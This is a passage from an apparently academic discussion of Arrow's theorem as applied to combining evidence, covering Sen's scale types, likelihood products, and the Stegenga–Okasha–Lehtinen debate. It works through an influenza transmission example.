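Lehtinen argues that the theorem matters in practice only if the actual rankings form a cycle. Every proof of it relies on a cyclic profile, and without a cycle majority voting gives an ordering. An investigator can check the actual rankings for a cycle. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) mentions the formal counterpart of this idea, that a majority rule defined only where the majorities form an ordering satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions.

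Investigators still need a plan for cyclic profiles. They can decline to rank the hypotheses. That may be acceptable for scientists who can wait for more evidence, but not for health officials who have to issue advice. If investigators instead use another rule for these cases, they have a rule for every profile, and the theorem applies again.

Suppose they declare a three-way tie whenever there is a cycle. In the influenza cycle, contact then ties with droplet. Now suppose mode 2's ranking changes from droplet–airborne–contact to droplet–contact–airborne. This removes the cycle, so contact now beats droplet by two to one. The result for contact and droplet has changed even though their relative order is the same as before in every mode's ranking, which violates independence.

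How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. With three modes, three hypotheses and no ties, 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic, so the chance of a cycle is 5.6% if all profiles are equally likely. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) recounts that Guilbaud calculated in 1952 how often majority voting avoids a cycle. For three options, the share of cyclic profiles approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

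Equal likelihood is an artificial assumption, and *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) notes that critics have called it unrealistic. The assumption treats each mode's ranking as random and unrelated to the truth. If each mode instead has a 50% chance of giving the correct ordering, and otherwise gives one of the other five at random, cycles occur only 3.6% of the time. But if each mode gives one of the three orderings in the influenza cycle, all equally likely, cycles occur 22% of the time. The actual frequency depends on how the modes relate to the truth and to each other. In the AI benchmarks that Gordienko and colleagues studied, majorities formed an ordering much more often than they would have with random rankings.

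Some philosophers have replied to Okasha that rationality comes in degrees. They argue that rejecting a rule because it failed on only one profile in 216 would be overcautious, like taking a certain £100 over an almost certain £200. This reply keeps unrestricted domain, so the rule must accept every profile, but it weakens ordered output, so the rule has to return an ordering only for a large enough share of them.

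A low failure rate is not enough to make a rule acceptable, however, because the rule may be almost a dictatorship. One such rule follows mode 1 except when mode 1 ranks contact above droplet and all the other modes disagree, in which case it ranks droplet above contact. This rule satisfies unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. It produces a cycle only when the exception applies and mode 1 ranks airborne between the other two. With three modes and no ties, that happens in 9 of 216 profiles, fewer than for majority voting. With ten modes, it happens in about one profile in 3,000.

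*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009) considers rules that satisfy unanimity and independence when all strict orderings are equally likely. It shows that unless such a rule is close to a dictatorship, its chance of failure stays above a fixed minimum, however many voters there are.

Kuhn's point that the standards for judging theories are imprecise suggests another way to reduce failures. If a scientist may reinterpret one criterion so that two neighbouring theories swap places in its ranking, a single swap is enough to remove any of the 12 cycles. But the choice of swap determines the winner. The influenza cycle has six possible swaps, two for each mode, and each of the three routes wins after two of them. It would make sense to swap the pair that the evidence separates least, but an investigator cannot tell from the rankings alone which pair that is.

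## Cardinal and comparable evidence: when the impossibility disappears

An investigator who has numbers can see how strongly each mode of evidence favors one hypothesis over another. Likelihoods of 0.60 for contact and 0.50 for droplets give the same ranking as 0.90 and 0.10, but the first pair is weak evidence for contact and the second is strong. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen worked out which kinds of numerical information remove Arrow's impossibility and which leave it in place, as rankings do. Okasha applied Sen's analysis to science.

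### One cycle, two answers

Suppose that the three modes in the influenza cycle give these likelihoods.

| First table | Contact | Droplet | Airborne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mode 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Mode 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.0405 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Now suppose that they give these instead.

| Second table | Contact | Droplet | Airborne |
|---|---|---|---|
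| Mode 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mode 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Mode 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.162 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

Each mode ranks the routes in the same order in both tables. Suppose the modes, unlike the two doctors' reports, are independent given each hypothesis. Then the probability of all the evidence under each hypothesis is the product of the three likelihoods. These products rank the routes droplet, contact, airborne in the first table and contact, airborne, droplet in the second. An investigator who starts with equal probabilities for the routes should end up 70% confident in the droplet route in the first case and 91% confident in the contact route in the second.

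Any rule that takes only rankings has to return the same ordering for both tables, so that ordering must be wrong for at least one of them, whether or not the rule meets Arrow's conditions.

Contact has a higher product than airborne in both sets, although modes 2 and 3 favour airborne. They favour it by at most 4 to 3, while mode 1 favours contact by 6 to 1 in the first table and 18 to 1 in the second.

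### Scores and permitted rescalings

In Sen's framework, voters supply utility functions instead of rankings. For evidence, each mode $i$ gives every hypothesis $H$ a numerical *score* $s_i(H)$, which is higher for better-supported hypotheses. A *score profile* is a list of these functions, one for each mode, and the rule turns each score profile into an overall ordering.

Arrow's conditions carry over with small changes. The rule must accept every score profile, and no mode may be a dictator. If every mode gives $H_1$ a higher score than $H_2$, the rule must rank $H_1$ above $H_2$. Independence becomes *independence of irrelevant scores*. If no mode's score for $H_1$ or $H_2$ differs between two profiles, the rule must order the pair the same way in both.

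A rule can easily meet all of these conditions, for example by adding up each hypothesis's scores. But adding makes sense only if the modes' scores are in the same units. In the first table, the sums are 1.20 for contact, 1.50 for droplet and 0.80 for airborne. If mode 3's scores were on a scale ten times as large, the sums would be 5.25, 5.10 and 5.30, and the order would be reversed.

Sen therefore adds an *invariance condition*. It specifies which rescalings leave the information in the scores unchanged and requires the rule to return the same ordering after any of them. The permitted rescalings define the type of scale.

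| Scale | Permitted rescalings | What they preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Order | The fruitfulness of theories |
| Cardinal | $s \to as + b$, with $a > 0$ | Order and comparisons of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | $s \to as$, with $a > 0$ | Also ratios | Length |
| Absolute | None | The numbers themselves | The number of parameters in a model |

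Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, use the more common name *interval scale* for a cardinal one.

Comparability is a separate matter. The modes' scores are *non-comparable* if each mode may undergo a different permitted rescaling, and *fully comparable* if all the modes must undergo the same one. Cardinal scores can also be *unit comparable*, an intermediate case in which $a$ must be the same for every mode but $b$ may differ, as if all the modes used degrees of the same size but different zero points.

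Stegenga explains comparability with two travellers, Alexa and Beth, who may double their utilities only if they both do so, and calls this a needless constraint on them. In a 2015 reply, Okasha points out that the constraint is on the rule. The rule must give the same answer when both utilities double, and if the utilities are not comparable, it must also give the same answer when only one doubles, which is harder to satisfy. The more rescalings leave the information unchanged, the less information there is and the stricter the invariance condition, which places no constraint on the rule when the scales are absolute.

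### Arrow's independence has two parts

Arrow's setting corresponds to *ordinal non-comparability*, where each mode's scores may be rescaled by any increasing function, independently of the other modes. Okasha notes that Arrow's independence condition is equivalent to ordinal non-comparability together with independence of irrelevant scores.

To see why, suppose a rule meets both conditions, and take two score profiles such that each mode's ranking of contact against droplet is the same in both. For each mode, some increasing function turns its two scores in the first profile into its two scores in the second. Apply that function to all the mode's scores in the first profile. By ordinal non-comparability, the overall ordering does not change. Contact and droplet now have the same scores in both profiles, so by independence of irrelevant scores the rule orders them the same way. Therefore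 only the modes' rankings of the pair can affect how the rule orders it, as Arrow's condition requires.

Conversely, a rule that orders each pair using only the modes' rankings of that pair meets both conditions, because it does not depend on the size of the scores or on any third hypothesis.

There are therefore two ways to relax Arrow's independence. The Borda count uses only order, so it satisfies ordinal non-comparability, but its ranking of contact and droplet can change when airborne's scores do. Multiplying likelihoods ranks contact and droplet differently in the two influenza tables, even though the modes' rankings are the same in both. However, airborne's likelihoods don't affect how it ranks that pair. Okasha describes the second approach as giving up the letter of Arrow's condition while keeping its spirit.

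Stegenga tries to go further and separate ordinality from non-comparability, so that independence has three parts. Okasha doubts this is possible, because an invariance condition has to specify which rescalings are permitted, and they can't be specified from non-comparability alone, without knowing the type of scale.

### Why cardinal scores are not enough

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, credit Sen with showing in 1970 that replacing rankings with cardinal scores, whose differences are meaningful, does not avoid Arrow's conclusion if the scores are non-comparable.

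The reason is that two points determine a straight line. Suppose a mode scores contact 9, droplet 3 and airborne 0. If we divide each score by 6 and add 4.5, the scores become 6, 5 and 4.5. On a cardinal scale these carry the same information, so a gap of 6 between contact and droplet means no more than a gap of 1. More generally, if $s(H_1) > s(H_2)$, we can turn these scores into any other two numbers $p > q$ by choosing

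$$a = \frac{p - q}{s(H_1) - s(H_2)}, \qquad b = p - a\,s(H_1).$$

If the mode ties the two hypotheses, adding a constant turns their score into any other.

Now take two score profiles that agree on how each mode ranks a pair. By choosing $a$ and $b$ separately for each mode, we can give the pair the same scores in both profiles. Independence of irrelevant scores then requires the same overall ranking of the pair in both. The rule can therefore use only how each mode orders the pair, as in Arrow's setting, so Arrow's theorem applies.

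Cardinal scores contain more information than a ranking, but the difference appears only with three or more hypotheses. In the example, the gap between contact and droplet is twice the gap between droplet and airborne, both before and after the rescaling. A rule can use this extra information only if it violates independence of irrelevant scores.

One such rule rescales each mode's scores so that its best hypothesis gets 1 and its worst gets 0, then adds them up. In the first influenza table, contact gets 1.5, droplet 1.8 and airborne 1.11. In the second, they get 1.88, 1.06 and 1.5. The rule reproduces the order of the products in both tables, so it does better there than any rule that uses only rankings. But if airborne's likelihood from mode 2 in the first table were 0.90 instead of 0.20, mode 2's scores would cover a wider range, which would shrink droplet's lead over contact in that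 mode. Contact would still have 1.5 but droplet would fall to 1.4, even though neither route's likelihoods had changed.

If cardinal scores are unit comparable, adding them up is a good rule, because adding a different constant to each mode's scores changes every hypothesis's total by the same amount, and multiplying all the scores by a common factor leaves the order of the totals unchanged. Comparability can be enough even when the scale is only ordinal. If all the modes must undergo the same increasing rescaling, a rule can rank each hypothesis by its lowest score from any mode. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions as Sen restates them, but it uses only the least favourable evidence for each hypothesis.

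### Why ratio scales can be enough

A ratio scale permits rescaling only by multiplying every score by the same number. Contact's new score therefore determines droplet's new score, and the ratio between them stays the same. A rule can use that ratio without reference to a third hypothesis.

If the scores are positive, the rule can multiply them, which, unlike addition, doesn't require the modes to share a unit. For example, doubling all of mode 1's likelihoods and dividing all of mode 2's by three changes every hypothesis's product by the same factor, two thirds, so the order of the products stays the same. The rule meets the other conditions too. If every mode gives $H_1$ a higher score than $H_2$, $H_1$ has the higher product. The product for a hypothesis depends only on its own scores, and a small difference between hypotheses in one mode can be outweighed by larger differences in others.

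Likelihoods fit this description well, because adding irrelevant detail to a report multiplies them all by the same factor. If the people running an animal experiment also toss a fair coin and record the result, the probability of the whole report halves under each of the three hypotheses, because the coin has nothing to do with influenza. The ratios between the likelihoods stay the same.

Stegenga argues that scores must share a scale to be comparable. Okasha replies that separate ratio scales still allow comparisons of percentage changes. In the first influenza table, going from contact to droplet lowers mode 1's likelihood by 17% and raises mode 2's by 300%. These figures do not depend on either mode's unit, and this limited comparability is enough to avoid the impossibility.

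Okasha takes this result from Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, who also determine which rules are available. They assume unanimity and *continuity*, which means that small enough changes in the scores never overturn a strict overall ranking. If a rule judges each hypothesis only by its scores, and the scores are positive or zero, it must rank hypotheses by a weighted product,

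$$s_1(H)^{w_1} \times s_2(H)^{w_2} \times \dots \times s_n(H)^{w_n},$$

where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. If only one weight is positive, that mode is a dictator, but any other choice of weights avoids dictatorship.

The result depends on excluding negative scores. If scores can be negative, multiplication violates unanimity. Suppose two modes both give contact −1 and droplet −2. Contact scores higher on both modes, but droplet has the higher product, 4 compared with 1. Weymark and Tsui prove that when scores can be any real numbers, only dictatorships satisfy the conditions.

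*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a shorter proof, and the case of two modes shows its main idea. Each hypothesis then has a pair of scores, such as (2, −1), and the proof compares it with a neutral hypothesis that scores (0, 0). Rescaling the two scores separately can turn any pair of non-zero scores into any other pair with the same signs, but it leaves (0, 0) unchanged. So the hypotheses with a positive first score and a negative second score must all rank above the neutral one, all rank below it, or all tie with it. They cannot all tie, because (2, −1) must rank above (1, −2) by unanimity.

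Suppose that hypotheses with mixed signs always rank below neutral, whichever mode gives the negative score.

1. By unanimity, (0, −1) ranks below (1, −½), which has mixed signs, so (0, −1) ranks below neutral too. The same argument applies to any hypothesis with one zero and one negative score.
2. By continuity, (0, −1) also ranks below hypotheses that are close enough to neutral, such as $(-\delta, 0)$ for some small $\delta$. In the same way, $(-\delta, 0)$ ranks below $(0, -\varepsilon)$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
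3. Multiply mode 2's scores by $\varepsilon$. The first comparison in step 2 now puts $(0, -\varepsilon)$ below $(-\delta, 0)$, which contradicts the second.

So for at least one mode, a positive score puts a hypothesis above neutral even when the other mode's score is negative. A parallel argument shows that for at least one mode, a negative score always puts a hypothesis below neutral. The two modes must be the same, or some hypothesis would rank both above and below neutral. Nebel then extends the result to comparisons between any two hypotheses. If all scores are positive, no hypothesis has scores of mixed sign, so the argument cannot start.

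This matters for the choice of a measure of support. The difference measure gives a hypothesis a negative score when evidence lowers its probability. If investigators knew these scores only up to a separate unit for each mode, they could avoid a dictator only by giving up another condition. A zero that stands for neutral evidence is therefore less useful than the zero of a likelihood, which means that the evidence was impossible if the hypothesis is true. In a product with equal weights, one likelihood of zero puts a hypothesis at the bottom of the ranking.

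Different modes may also have different types of scale. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the economist Anna Khmelnitskaya, which shows that some plausible conditions for combining scores of different types cannot all be met. One response is to reduce all the scores to rankings, but this wastes information. Another is to turn the rankings into numbers, for example with Borda points, but this conversion is arbitrary. Hedden and Nebel think the theorem depends on too strict a view of how measurement limits the ways of combining scores. If at least two modes have positive ratio scales, an investigator can also meet Arrow's four conditions by multiplying the scores from those modes and using the others only to break ties, but the modes that supply only rankings will then hardly ever matter.

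### When a mode's reliability is unknown

A likelihood is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Suppose an experiment uses ten animals in one cage, and the analysts treat them as ten independent observations. If one animal's infection spreads to all the others, the ten identical results amount to a single observation. The analysts have raised that observation's probability to the tenth power, so the correct likelihood is the tenth root of the one they report.

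We can represent errors of this kind by an exponent $a$, which turns a reported likelihood $L$ into $L^a$. An exponent of 1 leaves the likelihood unchanged. An exponent of ½ reduces a likelihood ratio from 9 to 3, and an exponent of 2 increases it from 9 to 81. No positive exponent changes the mode's ranking. However, investigators may not know the exponent for each mode.

An unknown exponent alone does not restore the impossibility. Since $\ln L^a = a \ln L$, the exponent multiplies the logarithms of the likelihoods by a constant, so they have a ratio scale. Likelihoods between 0 and 1 have negative logarithms, so $-\ln L$ is positive. An investigator can therefore multiply the values of $-\ln L$ across modes for each hypothesis and put the hypothesis with the lowest product first. In the first influenza table, this gives 0.77 for contact, 0.32 for droplet and 2.57 for airborne, the same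 order as the products of the likelihoods. Changing any mode's exponent multiplies all three numbers by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

This rule meets the formal conditions but is a poor guide to evidence. Suppose the people responsible for mode 2 toss a fair coin three times and add the results to their report, which divides all their likelihoods by eight. Contact now gets 1.62 and droplet 1.65, so the verdict reverses and contact takes first place, even though the coin tosses have nothing to do with influenza.

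To exclude such rules, we should also require that multiplying all of a mode's likelihoods by a constant make no difference. The permitted rescalings are then $L \to cL^a$, with $a$ and $c$ positive and chosen separately for each mode. In logarithms,

$$\ln L \to a \ln L + \ln c.$$

This is a cardinal scale without comparability, so the two-point argument applies and the impossibility returns. Because the constant is arbitrary, only the ratio of two likelihoods carries information. The exponent is also arbitrary and can turn any ratio above 1 into any other ratio above 1, so the ratio shows only which hypothesis the mode favours.

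The influenza tables show how much this loses. For contact against droplet, the likelihood ratios from the three modes are 1.2, 0.25 and 1.125 in the first table, and 9, 0.8 and 4.5 in the second. Raising the first three ratios to the powers of about 12.1, 0.16 and 12.8, respectively, gives the second three. A rule that allows for every exponent and meets independence of irrelevant scores must therefore order contact and droplet the same way in both tables. Simply multiplying the ratios, however, puts droplet ahead in the first table and contact ahead in the second.

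The difficulty comes from not knowing how reliable the modes are *relative to one another*. If they all have the same unknown exponent, the product of the likelihoods is raised to that power, which doesn't change its order. The log-likelihoods are then unit comparable, and adding them is the same as multiplying the likelihoods.

Complete ignorance of the exponents is also an extreme assumption. Suppose investigators know that each mode's exponent lies between ½ and 2. In the first table, droplet still ranks first, contact second and airborne third for every combination of exponents in that range. In the second table, contact always ranks first, but the order of the other two depends on the exponents. Rough knowledge of reliability can therefore settle most or all of an ordering.

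Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, raise a more general problem with arguments from invariance, which is that Sen's framework cannot distinguish a change of units from a real change in what the numbers measure. In their example, two people get utilities of 40 and 70 from one option, and 50 each from another. The rule favours the option with the higher total utility unless somebody falls below a minimum of 25, in which case it favours the option whose worst-off person does better. Nobody falls below 25 here, so the first option wins by 110 to 100.

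If everyone's well-being really halves, the first option gives 20 and 35 and the second gives 25 each, so the second wins. If we also halve the unit, the utilities return to their original numbers, but the minimum becomes 50 and the second option still wins. A rule that takes only the utilities as input cannot rank the options differently when the numbers are the same. Morreau and Weymark therefore include the scale in the input, and apply independence only to profiles that use the same scale. Invariance then links the orderings for different scales but no longer forces a dictator, even if the scores are ordinal and non-comparable.

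This solution works when people know which scale they are using, as they do with metres and centimetres. It doesn't help when the exponent is unknown, because investigators who don't know a mode's reliability have no scale to record. They need information about reliability from another source.

### Bayesian and Akaike rules

Okasha illustrates the escape with two established methods. The first is Bayesian. It ranks theories by two criteria, prior probability and likelihood, which it combines by multiplying:

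$$P(H) \times P(E \mid H),$$

where $E$ is the evidence. Here the criteria take the place of modes, and $E$ can include all the evidence at once. If one theory has both a higher prior and a higher likelihood than another, it ranks higher. The order of two theories depends only on their own priors and likelihoods, and neither criterion always prevails.

The rule needs more than rankings. With priors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for contact, droplet and airborne, and likelihoods of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the products are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.04, so droplet comes first. Priors of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34 and likelihoods of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same ranking on each criterion, but the products are 0.27, 0.072 and 0.034, so contact comes first. Okasha treats probabilities as absolute numbers, though the rule would work equally well with separate ratio scales, since doubling every prior would double every product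 and leave their order unchanged.

The second method is the Akaike criterion. Okasha writes the score as

$$\ln L - k,$$

which is −½ times the AIC formula above, so it gives the same ranking but higher scores are better. The earlier models with two and six parameters, whose values of $\ln L$ were −50 and −48, score −52 and −54.

Unlike the Bayesian product, this score depends on the relative units of its two parts. If we triple both log-likelihoods, to −150 and −144, the scores become −152 and −150 and the larger model wins. Tripling a log-likelihood cubes the likelihood, as would happen if someone entered every data point three times by mistake. The Akaike criterion therefore gives sensible results only if the likelihood's exponent is known and reflects the true amount of independent data.

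### Richer information or a smaller domain?

Neither method accepts every possible list of scores, because priors and likelihoods lie between 0 and 1, and the priors of rival theories cannot add up to more than 1. Okasha tries to show that this restricted domain is not enough for the Bayesian rule to escape Arrow's theorem, and that the extra information is needed. He does so by proving that the impossibility would remain on the same domain if the scores were only ordinal and non-comparable.

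The proof has two steps. First, suppose that some rule met Arrow's other conditions for all scores between 0 and 1, using only their order. An increasing function such as $e^x/(1+e^x)$ maps all the real numbers into that range without changing their order. We could therefore apply such a function to any scores and then use the rule on the results. That would give us a rule that meets the same conditions on the unrestricted domain, which Arrow's theorem rules out.

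Second, Okasha assumes that the theories cover every possibility, so that the priors add up to exactly 1. Dividing each prior score by the total achieves this and preserves the order. But changing one theory's score then alters the priors of all the others, so Okasha has to show that independence of irrelevant scores still holds. The argument relies on being able to keep the priors of two theories fixed while giving the remaining theories any order we like.

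With exactly three theories this is impossible, because the priors of two determine the third. The conclusion fails too, so the restricted domain alone is enough to avoid the impossibility. One counterexample is the rule that puts the theory with the highest prior first and orders the other two by likelihood. If theories tie for the highest prior, they all go above the rest and are ordered among themselves by likelihood. This rule uses only rankings, respects unanimity, and makes neither criterion a dictator. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant scores, because the priors of any two theories determine the third, and therefore which theory has the highest.

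This exception is narrow. The result holds for four or more theories, including the five in Okasha's example. The proof then needs an extra step, which shows that we can reach any order of the remaining theories through a series of changes that each leave the two priors in question fixed. The result also holds for three theories if their priors may add up to less than 1, which leaves some probability for theories that nobody has thought of. The exceptional rule is also unattractive, because the theory with the highest prior stays in first place even if the evidence refutes it.

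Okasha claims that a similar proof works for the Akaike criterion, but he overlooks Morreau's point that simplicity is rigid. Rules that use only rankings, such as always putting the simplest model first, can then meet the other conditions. The Akaike criterion still needs numbers to weigh a gain in fit against an extra parameter.

### Which rule to choose

Okasha points out that avoiding Arrow's impossibility brings back Kuhn's problem, because many rules now meet the conditions. The Bayesian rule still meets Arrow's conditions if we square the likelihood before multiplying it by the prior. The Akaike criterion still meets them if we subtract 0.4 for each parameter instead of 1, but the six-parameter model with $\ln L = -48$ then beats the two-parameter one by −50.4 to −50.8. In the influenza tables, any of the three routes can win if we give enough weight in the product to the mode that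 ranks it first.

Okasha leaves open whether further conditions could reduce the choice to a single rule. Economists have found conditions that pick out particular rules for combining people's utilities, but Okasha doubts that these conditions would be defensible for theories. Bayesians and supporters of Akaike's criterion defend their formulas with arguments from outside social choice theory.

For independent modes, probability theory supplies such an argument. If the likelihoods are correct, the probability of all the evidence is their product, which gives each mode a weight of 1. The weight $w_i$ in Weymark and Tsui's formula raises a mode's reported likelihoods to a power, so it has the same effect as the exponent that corrects them. Investigators who accept this argument can still disagree about the weights, but they are then disagreeing about how reliable each mode is, which further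 evidence may settle.

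## The dispute over whether real evidence supplies comparable numbers

Investigators can avoid the impossibility if their evidence supplies comparable numbers. Stegenga argues that in much of science it does not, because a mode of evidence usually justifies only a ranking of the hypotheses. Lehtinen accepts the proof but disputes this claim, and Okasha disputes the corresponding claim about theory choice.

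### Indeterminate likelihoods

The argument has four steps.

1. Every plausible numerical measure of support depends on the likelihood.
2. To assess the evidence from a real study, a scientist has to weigh many features of it, including its quality, its relevance to the hypothesis and its salience, meaning the strength of the result.
3. There are many equally rational ways to weigh these features, and they contradict each other.
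4. In many cases, therefore, the likelihood has no determinate value, and neither does any measure of support that depends on it. A ranking may still be possible.

The first step is sound for the measures that Bayesians use. Stegenga lists five, including the difference measure, the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and the ratio of the likelihood to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. The last contains the likelihood, and the others depend on it because Bayes' theorem uses it to calculate the new probability.

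Stegenga accepts that some likelihoods are easy to work out. If a hypothesis entails the evidence, the likelihood is 1, and if it rules the evidence out, the likelihood is 0. If the hypothesis describes a chance process, such as drawing balls from an urn with a known mix of colours, the calculation is routine. The probability of the map of infections on the grounded aeroplane is harder to work out. Under the airborne hypothesis, it depends on how much virus the passenger gave off, how well the cabin was ventilated and how much people moved about, and two competent investigators could make different assumptions about each of these. The philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour had raised similar doubts, and Glymour held that determinate likelihoods are available only in rare circumstances.

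A reviewer of the paper suggested that investigators could state their background assumptions and then work out the likelihood. Stegenga replies that this helps only in limited circumstances. Stating the assumptions does at least show where investigators disagree, and they can repeat the calculation for each reasonable set of assumptions and report the range of answers.

The range matters because of an objection Stegenga considers, that if rational people can disagree about likelihoods, they might disagree about rankings too. He answers that a number requires more than a ranking does, and that his argument applies only to the extra part. We can often know that one hypothesis has better support than another without knowing by how much.

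That is true only if the reasonable assumptions differ in a particular way. If they all make the seat map between 2 and 5 times as probable under airborne spread as under contact, they give a range as well as a ranking, and the range is more informative. If some of them instead made the map more probable under contact, there would be no agreed ranking. To leave investigators with only a ranking, the reasonable assumptions would have to give ratios from barely above 1 to enormously high, but never below 1. This could happen, but there is no obvious reason to expect it in most of science.

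### The weak and strong ordinality theses

In a footnote, Stegenga distinguishes two conclusions that one might draw from the premise that absolute measures of support are not always available. The *weak ordinality thesis* is that it is better to assume, in particular cases, that we have only an ordering. The *strong ordinality thesis* is that an ordering is the only thing we can know we always have.

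Stegenga says that a general defence of restricting rules to rankings needs the strong thesis, but that his argument supports only the weak one. The strong thesis also requires that whenever we lack an absolute measure, an ordering is the most we can have, so it is false if we can have more than an ordering but less than an absolute measure. Stegenga knows of no general way to get such intermediate information, and suggests the modest view that there may be no general fact about how much information is available.

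Some evidence supplies more than a ranking but less than exact likelihoods, and that is enough to refute the extra assumption. Examples include likelihoods known only up to a common factor and the grades that Boyer-Kassem proposes for theories. A range of likelihood ratios can also settle a question that rankings would get wrong. Suppose that the seat map favours airborne spread over contact by between 2 and 5 to 1, and that two other modes of evidence each favour contact by between 1.1 and 1.3 to 1. If the modes are independent, the two that favour contact have a combined ratio of at most 1.69 to 1. Airborne spread therefore has the better support whichever values in these ranges are correct, although two of the three modes rank it lower and no likelihood is known exactly.

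The weak thesis is easier to defend, but it amounts to advice about what to assume. Whether that advice is good depends on the case. An investigator who knows the ranges in this example has no reason to assume that only the rankings are available.

### What to do with finer information

Lehtinen makes this complaint about whole bodies of evidence. Even if some modes supply only rankings, others may supply more, and it makes little sense to throw the extra information away. An election may have millions of voters, whereas evidence rarely comes from more than about a dozen modes, so an investigator can look at each one closely. Some modes are also easy to compare. Climate models, for example, forecast different average temperatures, but they all do so in degrees.

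Stegenga largely concedes the point in his 2015 paper on theory choice, where he says it would be irrational to ignore richer information when it is available. But he argues that it usually isn't available for all the criteria at once.

The 2013 paper also includes the objection that counting the intensity of people's preferences would benefit fanatics at the expense of moderates. Lehtinen asks what a fanatical mode of evidence would be, and answers with a table of scores. The three rankings in the table form the influenza cycle, so the version below replaces Lehtinen's $x$, $y$ and $z$ with the three routes.

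| | Contact | Droplet | Airborne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mode 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Mode 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Total with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 1.03 |

A rule that uses only the rankings, and favours no mode or hypothesis, must produce a tie. With the scores and equal weights, droplet wins, mainly because its mode 1 score is so close behind contact's. If mode 3 turns out to be extremely reliable and the other two rather unreliable, the weights become 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Airborne spread then wins easily and droplet falls to last place. (The paper prints droplet's new total as 0.1, a slip that does not affect the order.) Apparent fanaticism in a mode is just a strong result or a reliable method, and Lehtinen sees no reason to ignore either.

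The scores could be logarithms of likelihoods, with a constant added for each mode. Adding them would then be correct for independent modes, and the weights would serve as the exponents that correct for unreliability. The scores cannot be likelihoods themselves, because each route gets a zero from one mode, and a likelihood of zero would rule that route out.

Lehtinen reports that Stegenga objected in a written response that the table assumes the modes are comparable, which he had denied. Lehtinen answers that the argument about fanatics makes the same assumption, because nobody can tell a fanatic from a moderate without comparing intensities. This is a good reply to that argument, but Stegenga had used the argument only for preferences, and the argument from indeterminate likelihoods does not depend on it.

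The table also shows that identifying the right route depends on knowing the weights. Mode 3 gives droplet a score of zero, so airborne spread overtakes droplet if mode 3 has more than 1.6 times the weight of each of the others. An investigator who misjudged the modes' relative reliability by a factor of two could easily name the wrong route. A mode can also have undue influence, as a fanatic would, when the strength of its results is overstated. The analysts who counted ten animals in one cage as ten independent observations would report a far stronger result than they had. The remedy is to correct that mode's likelihoods, which requires knowing about the cage, rather than ignore the strength of every mode's results.

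### Choosing and weighting the modes

Lehtinen next argues that investigators have to judge which modes are relevant enough to include, and that in doing so they already compare them. Someone who includes only animal experiments and clinical reports gives those two modes some weight and all other sources none.

Stegenga can reply that the decision to include all three modes shows only that each has a weight above zero, which doesn't settle which route wins. In Lehtinen's own table, any of the three routes can win with positive weights. Droplet spread wins with equal weights, airborne spread wins with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and contact wins by 1.005 to 0.95 with weights of 1, 0.05 and 0.05.

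The choice of modes is still a problem. Lehtinen points out that Baumann and Okasha judge theories by different lists of criteria, and argues that if nobody can weigh the criteria, nobody can select them either. Stegenga discusses the same difficulty under the heading "Voter fraud". Philosophers have proposed many lists of theoretical virtues. Carl Hempel's includes the prediction of new phenomena, Bas van Fraassen's includes elegance, and Helen Longino's includes applicability to human needs. One can also split a vague virtue such as simplicity into several precise ones, with no clear stopping point.

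But Stegenga adds that this may make no difference, since the impossibility holds for any reasonable list. He is right about the theorem, although for a scientist who wants to know which theory is best, the list can matter as much as the rule. The verdict on influenza, for example, changed when the three animal experiments were counted separately.

Lehtinen also argues that since modes, unlike citizens, have no right to equal treatment, the only good reason to weight them equally, as majority voting and the Borda count do, is a judgement that they are equally relevant and reliable. That judgement is itself a comparison of the modes. Lehtinen concludes that if Stegenga's theorem applies to such rules, the modes must be comparable after all, and if it doesn't, the theorem is irrelevant to the rules people actually use.

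The dilemma conflates two kinds of comparison. A rule relies on comparability in Sen's sense only if it compares the size of one mode's scores with the size of another's. The Borda count never does this, whatever the reason for using it, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem also does not assume equal weights, as Stegenga points out in a reply to Weber. This leaves Lehtinen's narrower point that anyone who gives the modes equal weight needs a reason for doing so, and that ignorance of their reliability is not a very good one.

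Lehtinen thinks that investigators who know nothing about the relative reliability of the modes should not amalgamate the evidence, and should try to learn more about how reliable the modes are. Stegenga could accept this advice and keep the proof intact, because a rule that gives no answer for some profiles violates ordered output. But, as with cycles, refusing to answer does not help policy makers who have to act, and Lehtinen admits that they may have to act on conflicting evidence.

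Lehtinen goes further and suggests that scientists should usually avoid mechanical rules and look closely at the evidence and the methods behind it. But Arrow's theorem can apply to judgement too. If an investigator always reaches the same verdict from the same evidence, their judgements follow some function, even if nobody has written it down. If that function uses only the modes' rankings, the theorem applies to it. Judgement helps when it draws on information that the rankings omit, such as how the experimenters housed the animals.

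### The exchange in *Mind*

In 2015 the journal *Mind* published Stegenga's criticism of Okasha's numerical escape, together with a reply. Both papers are about theory choice. Stegenga claims that, for most criteria and most theories, scientists have only rankings that they cannot compare, not that they ought to restrict themselves to such rankings.

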